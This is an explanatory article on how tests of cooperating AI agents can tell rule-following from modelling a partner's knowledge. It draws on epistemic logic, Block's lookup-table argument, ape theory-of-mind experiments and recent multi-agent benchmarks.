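# Telling scripted cooperation from modelling what a partner knows in tests of AI agents

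## What is the difference between following a protocol and modelling what a partner knows?

An AI agent is a program, now usually a large language model with access to tools, that works on a task over many steps by choosing actions and reading the results. Developers increasingly have several agents work together, and researchers test how well these teams cooperate. A team can pass such a test because someone specified in advance who should tell whom what, or because its members work out what their partners know and still need to hear. If the test only counts finished tasks, both kinds of team get the same score, even though their successes support different predictions about how the agents will do in other settings.

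A household task shows the difference. Agent A is in the kitchen and can see the fridge. Agent B is in the hall, holding a tray of food with both grippers, and cannot see into the kitchen. B has to carry the tray in while the fridge door is open, because it has no free gripper for the handle. Somebody in the house will open the door at a time neither agent can predict. A may send only one message during the episode, a limit test designers call a message budget. A task like this has an information asymmetry, meaning that one agent has a fact that another needs and lacks.

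Suppose A's instructions include "tell B when the fridge is open". A sees the door open and sends the message "the fridge is open". B comes in and puts the tray on a shelf.

If that sentence is deleted, A has only the information that the food must end up in the fridge, that B is in the hall with it, and that A can send one message. A can still succeed by reasoning that B's next move depends on whether the door is open, that B can't see the door from the hall, and that nobody else can tell B about it. B will therefore not find out unless A uses the message to tell it. A waits for the door to open and sends "the fridge is open", and B brings the tray. The transcript of this episode could match the scripted one word for word.

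### Protocol, partner model and convention

The deleted sentence is a prescribed protocol, meaning an instruction that specifies whom to inform, what to say and when to act. With it, A only has to find out whether the door is open, which A can do by looking. A doesn't have to think about B's view of the kitchen, because whoever wrote the instruction did so before the episode began.

Without the sentence, A chose its action using a partner model, which is its own estimate of what another agent knows, can see and can do. The estimate can be as simple as "B cannot see the door and is waiting for it", as in the fridge task.

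A might also send the message because of a convention, a way of coordinating that agents acquire in training or by habit. For example, A may have trained in thousands of simulated homes alongside partners that waited for announcements about doors, and now it announces every door it sees open, whoever is around. Nobody told A to do this in the current task, and A has formed no view about B. A can follow a convention without considering B, just as it can follow a protocol, but the convention also resembles partner modelling because A's instructions contain no coordination plan.

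The standard philosophical account of convention makes the third case harder to place. David Lewis's 1969 analysis, still arguably the received view according to *Convention for One Thought* (2026), treats a convention as an arbitrary, self-sustaining solution to a recurring coordination problem. Driving on the right is the usual example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), Lewis's conditions are that everyone conforms, expects the others to conform, and prefers to conform if the rest do, and that some other regularity would have served as well. All of this must also be common knowledge: everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. No explicit agreement is necessary. But people who meet these conditions hold many expectations about one another, so a full Lewisian convention already contains a good deal of partner modelling.

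Tyler Burge objected in 1975 that this credits the followers of a convention with too much understanding. He argued that an isolated society's language would still be conventional even if its members believed, for religious reasons, that no other language was possible. Burge's looser account seems to fit trained agents better, since A could keep announcing doors out of habit, without any expectation about who is listening. In machine learning, *ConventionPlay* (2026) describes a convention as a feature of two agents' joint behaviour that, once known, is enough for them to coordinate, and counts two agents as compatible if they earn a high joint score. That definition does not mention what either agent expects.

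Current language models use conventions of this kind. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, had models play a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and a wall hides the animal from Bob. Alice can signal by switching a light on or off, which loses no points, or give up 5 points to remove the wall. Bob earns the pair 10 points for a correct guess and loses them 10 for a wrong one. Either code, "light on means cat" or "light on means dog", would work if both players used it. Players who haven't agreed on a code do best to remove the wall, which guarantees them a net 5 points. In one episode Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, noted that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code but still signalled, using "on" for cat. GPT-5.2, as Bob, took "on" for dog to be the natural convention and guessed dog.

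Neither model had instructions about the light or evidence about how its partner would read it. Gemini 3 Pro kept to its code consistently, so it did well when its partner was a copy of itself. Someone who saw only those games might have concluded that it understood its partner. Hayler and colleagues caution that a model could fail this game because it reasons poorly about its partner or because it does not notice that they lack a shared convention, and the game cannot distinguish the two. Newer models do not clearly do better. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2.

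### Reporting what a partner knows and acting on it

Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the ability to attribute knowledge, beliefs and intentions to others. Researchers who test AI agents now often follow Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024, *Position*) in dividing it into literal and functional theory of mind. Literal theory of mind is the ability to answer correctly when asked what another agent knows or will do. If someone stops the fridge episode before A has sent anything and asks A whether B knows that the door is open, the right answer is no. Functional theory of mind is the ability to act well on what another agent knows or will do without being asked about it, as A does when it sends the message.

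Literal theory of mind is measured by prediction error, the difference between what the agent said its partner would do and what the partner did. For functional theory of mind, Riemer and colleagues use regret, which is the reward the agent would have earned with the best possible response to this particular partner minus the reward it earned.

Both versions of A have zero regret on the fridge task, including the one that only followed the sentence. The definition allows this because Riemer and colleagues want to measure the ability to adapt to a partner and do not require the agent to contain an explicit model of that partner. Functional theory of mind therefore describes performance. A partner model can produce that performance, but so can a well-written instruction when there is only one task and one partner.

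### The knowledge operator

Designers of these tests often need to state exactly who must know what by the end of a task, and they borrow a notation for this from epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge and belief. K_a(φ) means "agent a knows the fact φ". On the usual interpretation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) explains, K_a(φ) is true if φ holds in every situation compatible with what a knows. Let φ be "the fridge is open". Before the message, B has to allow for the door being open or shut, so K_B(φ) is false even when the door is open. The message rules out one of these two situations.

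*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of household tasks for teams of agents, uses a more practical rule, under which an agent knows a fact once it has observed it directly or received it in a message. A computer can check this against a log of the episode. But the rule counts a fact as known even if the agent never uses it.

The operator can apply to its own output, which gives statements about knowledge of knowledge.

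| Formula | Everyday example |
|---|---|
| K_a(φ) | Ana knows that the shop is shut, because she walked past it. |
| K_a(K_b(φ)) | Ana knows that Ben knows the shop is shut, because he answered her text about it. She need not stop him at the door. |
| K_a(K_b(K_c(φ))) | Ana knows that Ben knows that Carla knows the shop is shut, because Ben forwarded Carla's reply. Ana can expect Ben not to ring Carla about it. |

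A task's epistemic depth is the number of nested operators in its goal, so the formulas in the table have depths one, two and three. The fridge task as described needs only K_B(φ), which has depth one. If the goal also required A to be sure that B has heard, it would include K_A(K_B(φ)), which has depth two. If messages could get lost, A would then need to get a reply from B or see B come through the door. If a householder, C, also had to know that A knows that B knows, the depth would be three.

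A fact is easily confused with a partner's knowledge of it. In one failed episode that Juneja and colleagues examined, the goal required a teammate to know that a fridge was open. An agent opened the fridge on the third turn but never mentioned it, so φ (the fridge is open) was true and K_b(φ) (the teammate knows that it is open) was false.

The depth of a goal does not measure how much modelling an agent did to reach it. In the unscripted episode, A sent the message because it knew that B did not know about the door (K_A(¬K_B(φ))). That formula has two knowledge operators, though the goal has one. Conversely, if A were told to "tell B when the fridge is open, then wait for B to reply", it would reach a goal of depth two by obeying, without ever estimating what B knows.

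### Where a script stops working

A script covers the cases that its author foresaw. If B now has a camera feed from the kitchen, the scripted A still uses its only message to tell B about the door, which B can already see, when it could have told B which shelf is free. If the message is lost, the scripted A does nothing more because it has carried out its instruction, whereas an A that keeps track of what B knows may notice that no one has come in and walk to the hall. If B is no longer allowed into the kitchen, telling B about the door achieves nothing, and A has to find someone else to carry the tray.

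An author could add a clause for each of these cases, but a partner model is more useful in cases that no one wrote a clause for, and many of those arise in deployment. Hayler and colleagues point out that coding software already combines agents that run on models from different providers. Juneja and colleagues compare their restricted rooms to the zones that warehouse robots must stay in, and their message budgets to the single radio frequency that a rescue team shares. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) add in *The Collaboration Gap* that nobody can write a fixed protocol in advance for every real situation, or enforce one on agents that belong to other parties.

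*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) measured how much worse a team does under a fixed rule when a partner's need is hidden. One agent held a manual of 16 or 64 yes-or-no service decisions, and another knew which error code someone had to look up. Messages could use at most 64 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. When the error code was public, the agent following the rule sent the matching entry, and the team answered all 100 cases correctly. When only the partner knew the code, the agent sent entries in a set order until the budget ran out, and the team got 74 right. When the partner stated the code first, the team again got all 100 right.

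"Ask first" was also a protocol, because Chu and Shen fixed the order of speaking themselves, but it included a step in which the sender learns what its partner needs. The result therefore doesn't show that partner modelling works better than following a protocol. The agents also still had to carry out that step. Gemma, a smaller model, left out the error code in 32 of 50 exchanges, and its team answered 35 cases correctly with the ask-first order, compared with 37 with the fixed rule.

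### The case for protocols

Many engineers would simply write the sentence about the fridge into A's instructions, and there is good precedent for prescribing how machines communicate. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) gives the internet as the obvious example: standards such as TCP and HTTP fix the format, order and meaning of messages so that machines from different makers can exchange data reliably. These standards do a narrower job than a prescribed protocol in the sense used here, because two agents that share a message format still have to decide which of them needs to hear about the fridge.

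The engineering argument also applies to that decision. *Distributed Agent System* (2026) argues for moving rules about constraints and handoffs out of natural-language prompts, where they are vague and nobody can verify them, into formal structures that people can check, run and audit. An inference that A makes afresh in each episode offers no such assurance, because A might reason correctly in one episode and use up its message on the colour of the tray in the next.

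A good protocol can remove the need to know what a partner wants. Chu and Shen used a compact code to fit the whole manual within the 64-token budget, and the team answered all 50 sampled cases correctly without anyone asking for the error code. A larger manual with 1,024 entries needed a budget of 256 tokens, and the receiving model misread the table in 3 of 25 cases until Chu and Shen gave it more room to reason.

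However, stricter rules do not always make agents more reliable. *CypherMAS* (2026), a test of how reliably agents route messages through a network, compared a strict tool-based format with free text in eleven models. Free text raised the average success rate for seven models and lowered it for four. One DeepSeek model had a near-perfect success rate with free text but only 0.69 with the strict format. The best choice seems to depend on the model and the shape of the network, so a builder would have to try both formats.

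The scripted A may well be the better agent in a house where B always waits in the hall, since it cannot reason its way to a wrong conclusion about B. If the test is meant to establish that trays reach the fridge in this house, a pass is good evidence, however A came to send the message. A pass is also some evidence that A will cope with a partner who stands somewhere else and can see something different if A worked out B's position, but almost none if A had the sentence in its instructions.

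## Can behaviour alone ever tell the two apart?

To interpret a pass this way, a tester has to find out how A came to send the message, but often has only a record of what A did. There is a short argument that no such record is ever enough to settle this.

An agent could produce its part of any finite log of successful coordination without estimating what its partner knew. It would only need a list with one rule for each step, of the form "if your history is exactly this, do that", where the history is everything the agent has seen and received so far. Fifty episodes of twenty steps give at most a thousand rules per agent. Philosophers call this underdetermination, because the same evidence fits both scripted cooperation and modelling what the partner knows.

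### Block's lookup table

A tester might answer that A should be judged by what it would have done if B had been standing somewhere else, rather than by the log. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that would get these hypothetical cases right as well. The paper argues against an idea behind the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. The idea is that a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to whatever the judge might type.

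Block considers all the strings of sentences that somebody could type in an hour. There are finitely many, because English has a finite number of words. A large team of programmers picks out every string in which one party's remarks make sense, perhaps by asking what Block's Aunt Bertha would say, and records them on tape. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded strings that begin with it, chooses one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge replies, it finds the strings that begin with all three sentences, chooses one and types the fourth, and so on. The machine has a sensible answer to anything the judge might type in the hour, but in Block's view it "has the intelligence of a toaster". The programmers did the thinking beforehand, just as whoever wrote the sentence about the fridge did for A.

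A table for the household agent would work the same way. If A makes one of m possible observations at each of T steps, the complete table has m + m² + … + m^T entries. With ten possible observations and twenty steps, it has about 10²⁰ entries.

Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues instead that the linguistic behaviour of Block's machine, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. Others would object that nobody could build the machine, since Block himself estimates that an hour's conversation would need around 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. A tester only has to judge whether the agent at hand is more likely to be following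 a list or modelling its partner, and the size of the list matters a great deal to that judgement.

### Why a scripted agent counts as knowing

Computer scientists who design networks often talk about knowledge, saying for instance that a sender knows its data arrived once it receives an acknowledgement. Halpern and Moses (1990) gave this way of talking a precise meaning in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, and the textbook *Reasoning About Knowledge*, by Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi, develops it at length.

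A run r is one complete history of a system, and R is the set of all runs that could happen. A point (r, t) is the run r at time t. Agent i's local state at that point, r_i(t), is the information that i can use to choose its next action. The definition is then:

An agent knows a fact at a given moment in one of a system's possible runs if and only if that fact is true at every moment, in any of those runs, when the agent has the same local state.

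Agent i knows φ if φ is true at every point where i has the same local state as it does now. The earlier account of K_a(φ) referred to situations compatible with what a knows, and those situations are the points where a has the same local state.

This definition of knowledge does not require any thinking. Moses (2016), in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, calls it "completely external" and applies it to the switch of a bed lamp. Under it, a switch in the off position knows that the lamp is dark, because the lamp is dark in every run where the switch is off. A switch in the on position knows that the lamp is lit only if R contains no run with a burnt-out bulb. Halpern and Moses point out that a processor can know something in this sense without being aware of it or computing anything. They do not think there is a single correct definition, and they suggest that for some purposes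 one might say a processor knows φ only if φ appears explicitly in its database. That is closer to a partner model, but a tester would have to look inside the agent to check it.

Moses connects knowledge to action with the knowledge-of-preconditions principle. If φ must be true whenever agent i performs an action, then i must know φ whenever it performs that action. His example is a cash machine that may pay out only to customers with good credit. When it cannot reach the bank's computers, it must refuse even a rich customer, although its specification mentions only the state of her account, not what the machine knows.

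To prove this, suppose i acts at some point without knowing φ. Then there is another point where i has the same local state and φ is false. If i's local state determines whether it acts, i acts there too, so φ is not a necessary condition for the action.

A difficulty arises when both agents in the fridge task follow scripts. A's rule is to message B when it sees the door open, and B's rule is to carry the tray in when A's message arrives. Both agents always follow their rules and remember what they have done. Let ψ be the statement "somebody has opened the fridge door", which stays true once it is true.

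1. A sends the message only if ψ is true. By the principle, A knows ψ when it sends, so K_A(ψ).
2. B goes in only if A has sent the message, so B knows that A has sent it.
3. In every run, if A has sent the message then A knows ψ. B therefore knows that A knows ψ, which is K_B(K_A(ψ)).

Two one-line rules have produced knowledge of depth two, in which one agent knows that another knows something. Moses proves that, in general, if k agents must act in a fixed order, the last can act only when it knows that the agent before it knows, and so on back to the first, for k levels of knowledge.

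The scripted A also knows that B does not know about the door, which seemed to be what distinguished the unscripted A. In this house, B can learn about the door only from A. Until A sends its message, B's local state could be the same whether the door is open or shut, so B does not know ψ. A can tell from its own state that it has not sent anything. K_A(¬K_B(ψ)) is therefore true of the scripted A, even though it has never considered what B knows.

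The theorem may be harder to apply to a real language model. As stated, it requires the agent's local state to determine its action, and a model that samples its words at random does not meet that requirement, although Moses says that variants exist for nondeterministic protocols. The theorem also requires ψ to be true whenever the agent sends its message, in every run. If a thoughtful agent announces a shut door as open once in a thousand runs, ψ is no longer a necessary condition for its message, and the theorem gives no reason to credit the agent with knowledge even in the other 999.

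However, these results all depend on which runs are in R. R could also include runs in which B has a camera feed from the kitchen and A can find this out. The scripted A sends its message in those runs too, so B's ignorance is no longer a necessary condition for sending it. B's ignorance is still necessary for a modelling A that reports the door only to a partner who needs to hear about it, so by the principle this A must know that B is ignorant. The definition can therefore separate the two agents when R includes these added runs, although it cannot in the original house.

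### The logical problem in research on apes

Psychologists had the same dispute about animals long before anyone tested language models. In 1978 Premack and Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. Researchers cannot ask a chimpanzee what its rival knows, so they have to judge from its behaviour.

Povinelli and his colleagues raised what is now called the logical problem. A chimpanzee can only work out what a rival sees from observable cues, such as the rival's posture and head direction. But a chimpanzee that had learned a rule about how rivals behave in that posture could make the same predictions without any concept of seeing. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* gives an example of such a rule: the other agent will approach an item if her eyes are open and her body is turned towards it. Some theorists doubt that any experiment could separate the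 two explanations.

Food-competition experiments show how the argument tends to go. *On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding* reports Hare and colleagues' finding that a subordinate chimpanzee prefers food that a dominant one did not see being hidden. A sceptic can explain this with the rule "avoid any food that the dominant has looked at", known as the evil-eye hypothesis. Kaminski, Call and Tomasello (2008) tested this rule with a game in which a chimpanzee and a competitor took turns choosing among three buckets. Both had watched an experimenter put food in one bucket, but only the subject had watched her put food in another. When the competitor had already chosen, out of the subject's sight, the subject avoided the food that both had seen, which by then was probably gone. An animal following the evil-eye rule should also have avoided that food when choosing first, and *Social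 cognition and metacognition in great apes* considers the rule refuted. But a sceptic can still propose another rule, such as "others look for things where they last saw them".

Heyes proposed a way out of this sequence in 1998, and Povinelli and Vonk later refined it. A chimpanzee first tries on two pairs of mirrored goggles, which look alike from outside except for the colour of their rims. It can see through only one pair. Then two people each put on a pair, and the chimpanzee chooses which of them to beg from. It has never watched anyone else wear the goggles, so it has had no chance to learn how people behave in them. If it prefers the person in the see-through pair, it seems to be using its own experience to work out what that person can see.

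The goggles test has produced mixed results. Chimpanzees showed no preference in an early version that used buckets with visors. Meltzoff and Brooks found that 18-month-old infants followed a blindfolded adult's gaze more if the infants had worn a blindfold they could see through. Karg, Schmelz and colleagues (2015), in *The goggles experiment*, adapted that study for 25 chimpanzees, using masks that looked opaque from the front. The chimpanzees looked where the masked experimenter was facing in about 60% of trials, whichever kind of mask they had experienced.

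In a second experiment, 18 chimpanzees, nearly all of them from the first, could steal food from boxes while a human competitor watched. One kind of lid was a screen that looked opaque to the chimpanzees when closed, though they had seen through it when it was open. The competitor could see through it in both positions. This time the chimpanzees preferred to reach into the box with the truly opaque lid. Karg and colleagues suggest that following a gaze is quick and takes almost no effort, so the animals may do it without working out whether the other can see. If so, the failure in the first experiment is weak evidence of what they can infer.

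Kano, Krupenye and colleagues, in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent’s action* (2019), combined the goggles idea with a test of false belief. They gave 47 apes experience of a cloth barrier that was either opaque or see-through up close, though the two versions looked identical from a distance. The apes then watched a video in which an actor sees a character hide an object in one of two boxes. While the actor is behind the barrier, the character moves the object to the other box and then takes it away. The actor comes back and reaches towards the middle for six seconds. An ape that thinks the actor could not see through the barrier should expect him to search the first box.

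The apes' first glances did not differ between the groups (P = 0.46), but their looking times did. Among the 30 apes in this comparison, those that had known the barrier as opaque looked relatively longer at the first box than the others did (P = 0.033), and only they favoured it above chance. This is fairly thin evidence for the mentalistic account, because only one of two measures showed an effect and the sample was modest.

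Kano and colleagues also addressed Heyes's objections to a similar study of infants. She had suggested that infants who knew the see-through blindfold might have found it less distracting and so watched the object more closely. In the ape study, both groups paid the same attention to the object's movements. The researchers also used cloth that the apes did not usually see, so that they would not recognise the material, and had the same experimenter make the same movements with both barriers.

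Results from other species and tasks are also mixed. Dogs failed a barrier test of this kind. *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors* reports that ravens generalised from their own experience of looking through a peephole to competitors they could not see, but did not anticipate how little of the room each peephole showed. It suggests that the birds might have a "minimal" theory of mind, which keeps track of what others have encountered without representing their beliefs. An AI agent's partner model could be equally simple, such as a list of what B has observed or received in a message.

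In *Differing views*, chimpanzees appeared to predict that a competitor would take the stick that looked longer from his side. This effect disappeared when the experimenters removed the chimpanzees' own preference for that stick, whereas 6-year-old children still succeeded. The chimpanzees may have been assuming that the competitor wanted what they wanted. An AI agent that made the same assumption could do well with a copy of itself, which is one reason to test it with independently made partners too.

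### Varying what the partner knows

The ape experiments suggest a practical test. A tester changes what the agent's partner knows, keeps the agent's instructions the same word for word, and checks whether the agent's behaviour changes to match in cases that nobody wrote a rule for.

For example, suppose that each message in the fridge task with the camera feed can carry only one fact, and that B can find a free shelf by trying them if A does not name one. The feed shows the door but not the shelves. B has the feed in half of the episodes, and A can find out whether B has it.

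| | B does not know the door is open | B can already see that the door is open |
|---|---|---|
| **Scripted A**, with the rule "tell B when the fridge is open" | Sends "the fridge is open". B brings the tray. | Sends "the fridge is open". B learns nothing new and has to hunt for a shelf. |
| **Modelling A**, with only the goal and the message budget | Sends "the fridge is open". B brings the tray. | Sends "the top shelf is free". B goes straight to it. |

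The agents behave identically in the first column, so a test with only those episodes cannot tell them apart, however many it includes. The second column alone is not enough either, because an A that never sends messages would also not tell B about the door. The test therefore needs to compare the two columns. Let D be the share of episodes in which A reports the door when B lacks the fact, minus the share in which A reports it when B has the fact. D is 0 for the scripted agent, for a silent one and for one that sends messages at random, and 1 for a modelling agent that makes no mistakes.

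For D to be informative, A must have a way to discover what B knows. If A's local state is the same in both columns, even a perfect reasoner will act the same way in both. There must also be a penalty for wasting the message, since otherwise a modelling agent might report the door anyway, to be safe. The chimpanzees in the mask experiment may have done something similar, since they followed the experimenter's gaze about as often with either kind of mask. Juneja and colleagues expect an agent without functional theory of mind to repeat information that its partners already have, but an agent with functional theory of mind might do the same if there were no penalty for sending messages.

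The camera feed is also a weak test if A's instructions or training mentioned cameras. A wall panel in the hall that A has already tried would be closer to the goggles. The panel shows the kitchen to some copies of A and is blank for others. Later, when A is in the kitchen, it learns that B is standing at the panel. Both groups have the same instructions, and nobody has told A what partners do at the panel, so any difference between the groups' messages must come from what each group found when it used the panel.

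### Could a richer rule do the same?

A sceptic can add to the script: "tell B when the fridge is open, unless B has a camera feed, in which case say which shelf is free." An agent following this script passes the camera test without modelling what B knows. If the tester replaces the camera with a window, the sceptic can add another clause. For any finite set of variations, some finite list of rules handles them all, so the underdetermination argument applies to this test too.

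One reply is that a script has to exist before the tester chooses the cases, whereas the sceptic can write the right clause after seeing the test. Suppose the script's author foresaw half of the situations a tester might think of, and wrote a special clause for each. If the tester picks ten situations at random, and the default rule would fail in all of them, the script gets all ten right about once in a thousand attempts. A modelling agent needs no special clauses. Success on new variations makes a script much less likely, though it doesn't prove that the agent models its partner.

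The other reply is that a script would have to be far larger than a record of what B knows. If B may or may not know each of 20 facts, there are over a million combinations (2²⁰), and a script that treats each combination separately needs a clause for each. An agent that keeps a record needs only 20 yes-or-no entries and a way to choose the most useful fact that B lacks. With three partners, the record grows to 60 entries and the number of combinations to more than 10¹⁸. Nobody would write a script that long, and an agent with limited memory couldn't store it.

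Block considered a similar proposal, which defines intelligence as giving sensible answers without an exponentially growing search. He replied that this no longer relies on behaviour alone, because it adds a condition on how the system works inside. That seems right, and the economy reply does depend on an assumption about what an agent can store. But testers can safely make that assumption in most cases if the test is large enough. Block also suggested that a machine with relatively few stored conversations and a bag of tricks might do as well as ordinary, easily bored people. Similar tricks may work on a benchmark with a small, fixed set of tasks.

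The sceptic could look for one short rule that covers every case, such as "tell your partner whatever it needs and does not know". But A cannot follow this rule without working out what B needs and does not know. It is also not a prescribed protocol in the terms used here, because it leaves A to decide whom to tell, what to say and when. Similarly, an ape in the goggles test might follow the rule "if I could not see through it, neither can he", but this rule is already a simple partner model because it uses the ape's own experience to estimate what someone else can see.

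The harder problem for AI agents is finding cases that are new to them. Kano and colleagues could make sure that their apes had never watched anyone use the barrier. Testers cannot be sure of this kind of novelty with a language model, because it was trained on an enormous amount of text that probably includes many stories about people who can or cannot see what is in the next room. Using odd devices and unusual combinations of facts makes it less likely that the model learned a ready-made answer, but cannot rule it out. The instructions are easier to control, because the tester can read them all and remove anything about what A should do about B.

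## How does dividing information between agents force the distinction?

Clean instructions help only if the task also requires coordination. If B could see into the kitchen from the hall, it would put the tray away whatever A did, and its success would not be evidence about A. Designers therefore give each agent facts that the others need but don't have, allow too few messages for the agents to share everything, and don't tell them how to use the messages.

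### A toy task

Suppose A is in the kitchen, and B is waiting in the hall with one of four equally likely loads: a tray of food, a pan of soup, a stack of plates or a box of knives. To put its load away, B needs to know which fridge shelf is free, which stove ring is on, which cupboard has room or which drawer is empty. B can't see or guess any of this, and has one attempt. A knows all four facts, and a camera in the hall shows A what B is carrying.

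Dividing the facts makes communication necessary, because B cannot succeed without hearing from A. But A may not have to think about B. If A can send as many messages as it likes, it can get a perfect score by following the rule "say everything you know" and listing all four facts in every episode, without looking at the camera.

Now suppose A may send only one message, containing one fact. If it always names the free shelf, B succeeds with the tray and fails with everything else, so the team scores 25%. A can do better only by matching its message to B's load. If A's instructions include a line for each load, such as "if B has the tray, name the free shelf", it only has to find the line for B's load. Without those lines, A has to work out for itself which fact to send.

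| Messages A may send | Advice in A's instructions | A simple way to get a perfect score |
|---|---|---|
| As many as it likes | None | Say everything |
| One fact | What to say for each load | Follow the matching line |
| One fact | None | Work out what B needs from what it is carrying |

Even in the last row, A could be following a convention, such as naming a shelf to anyone who has a tray.

A message budget also has to be tight enough to force a choice. Chu and Shen's 64-token limit no longer did this once they used a compact code. Designers can restrict communication in other ways. EnactToM also limits which rooms agents may enter, while other tests forbid agents to reveal certain facts or to send any messages.

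### The one-half bound

Zhu, He and colleagues (2026), in *GenCoord*, derive a limit on how often a team can succeed if its members cannot communicate. If two equally likely tasks look identical to an agent and have no acceptable action in common, the agent succeeds at most half the time.

Let P₁ be the set of actions that are acceptable in task 1 and P₂ the set that are acceptable in task 2. The agent may choose at random, so let μ(P₁) be the probability that its action is in P₁, and μ(P₂) the probability that it is in P₂. These probabilities are the same in both tasks, because the agent cannot tell which task it is in. Each task comes up half the time, so the agent's success rate is:

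½ μ(P₁) + ½ μ(P₂)

No action is in both sets, so μ(P₁) + μ(P₂) is at most 1, and the success rate is at most ½.

For example, B may know that it has to put the tray on either the top or the bottom shelf, with an equal chance of each. B will be right only half the time until it hears from A, however well it reasons. The two shelves have to be equally likely, because if the top shelf is correct in 90% of episodes, B can score 90% by always choosing it, and a tester might mistake this for good teamwork.

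The same reasoning shows how much a restricted message can help. Suppose there are n equally likely tasks, no two of which share an acceptable action, and A can send one of M messages, counting silence. B then has at most M ways of behaving, one for each message. For each way of behaving, the success probabilities across the n tasks add up to at most 1, so the team's success rate is at most M/n. With sixteen tasks and a light that A can only switch on or off, the limit is 2/16, or 12.5%. A designer can use this limit to check that a message budget is too small for A to identify every task, whatever code the agents invent.

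Zhu and colleagues tested the bound in the video game Minecraft, with pairs of agents built on a small language model. Each type of task had two versions, such as turning planks into a chest or into a crafting table, and the sender's request identified the right one for the receiver. The pairs succeeded in all 960 episodes with the request and in 50% of 960 episodes without it. When the researchers swapped in a request for the other version, the receiver carried it out in all 960 episodes, so the pairs failed every time.

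The receiver in the no-request condition was a separately trained model, so that comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the request. But Zhu and colleagues repeated the test with the same DeepSeek model in every condition, and success fell from 98.9% to 40.1% when the request was missing. In 165 of the 960 episodes without a request, the receiver produced no usable plan. Of the 795 plans that went ahead, 385 (48%) were right, close to the predicted half.

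A fixed rule can pass this test. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the receiving model with a simple program that carried out the correct assignment without calling a language model, the program succeeded in all 320 trials. The sender didn't have to decide what information its partner needed either, because the message format always included the sender's own steps and the steps it wanted from its partner. This design suits GenCoord's purpose, which is to make coordination more efficient, but a score above one half shows only that useful information reached the receiver, not that either agent modelled its partner.

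### Hidden profiles

Dividing the facts can leave an agent unsure, or confident of the wrong answer. To study how groups pool information, psychologists Stasser and Titus (1985) used a design known as a hidden profile, in which each member's information favours one candidate but the group's combined information favours another.

In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) built a version for language models. Five agents choose among four candidates, each scored from 1 to 5 on ten equally weighted criteria. All the agents see the same four criteria, which favour a decoy. The other six favour the target, and each agent sees only two of them. The decoy leads by 6 points on the criteria any one agent sees, but the target leads by 38 to 32 when the agents combine their evidence.

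An example shows how the seemingly contradictory margins can both hold. Suppose the decoy scores 5 on each shared criterion and 2 on each divided one, while the target scores the reverse.

| | Four shared criteria | Two divided criteria | One agent's total | All six divided criteria | Pooled total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Decoy** | 20 | 4 | 24 | 12 | 32 |
| **Target** | 8 | 10 | 18 | 30 | 38 |

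Each agent's total includes all four criteria that favour the decoy but only a third of those that favour the target. A vote doesn't help, because five agents who each add up their own scores correctly will all vote for the decoy.

The agents in the experiment were copies of llama3.1:8b, a small open-weight model. A single copy that saw all the evidence chose the target in 92.5% of the 200 items. When five copies each saw only part of the evidence and voted without talking, they got 7.7% right. Three rounds of debate raised this to 18.2%, still below the 25% expected from guessing.

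The debate records suggest why. Every agent mentioned all of its divided criteria in only 6% of items. Nearly 79% of first-round answers named the decoy, and an agent whose four peers agreed on the decoy abandoned it only 4.4% of the time. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a placebo debate, in which the agents received messages about a different item and scored 24.8%, better than in the real debate. The placebo messages could not have contained the missing evidence, so they probably just stopped the agents from reinforcing one another's mistake, and the answers drifted towards random guesses. The comparison is rough because the placebo debates used 48% more tokens.

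A debating agent that knew its peers lacked its two criteria would have had good reason to report them. But an agent that did not consider what its peers knew could have solved every item by following the rule "report every score you hold, count each criterion once, and choose the candidate with the highest total", because nothing in the design limited what the agents could say. The low scores show that this model failed to disclose and combine evidence, but not whether it failed because it did not realise what the others were missing.

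A message limit would make the design more useful for that purpose. With the scores in the table, the two candidates tie when an agent knows four of the divided criteria, and the target leads once it knows five. If each agent could report only one criterion, an agent that starts with two would hear four reports and need at least three of them to be new. Reporting a shared criterion or repeating one that a peer had just mentioned would waste a report, so the agents would have to keep track of what the others already know.

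This kind of test requires evidence to be divided between the agents. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that if the agents' private evidence adds nothing to what they all share, talking cannot give them more information about the answer, because each message depends only on its sender's evidence, earlier messages and chance. Debate might still help by making the agents think for longer, but a test designer should not count this as coordination.

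### Sharing everything and still failing

*SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides the data for 30 algorithmic problems among 2 to 100 agents. In one problem, each agent holds part of a list of numbers and all must report the same fact about the whole list, such as its maximum. In another, they have to sort the whole list. Depending on the version, the agents send messages to individuals, broadcast to everyone or write to shared files. They decide for themselves what to share, with whom and when, although the prompts include hints about the problem's structure.

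DeepSeek-V3.1, the best of three open-weight models, had an average success rate of 36.9%. Its rate fell from 61.2% with two agents to 18.1% with a hundred. The models date from 2025, so the exact percentages may be a poor guide to current ones, but the kinds of failure are informative. Liu and colleagues found that agents often submitted an answer before they had enough data, settled on different answers or made mistakes in the final calculation. In one run, an agent submitted its answer after contacting only 28 of the 100 agents.

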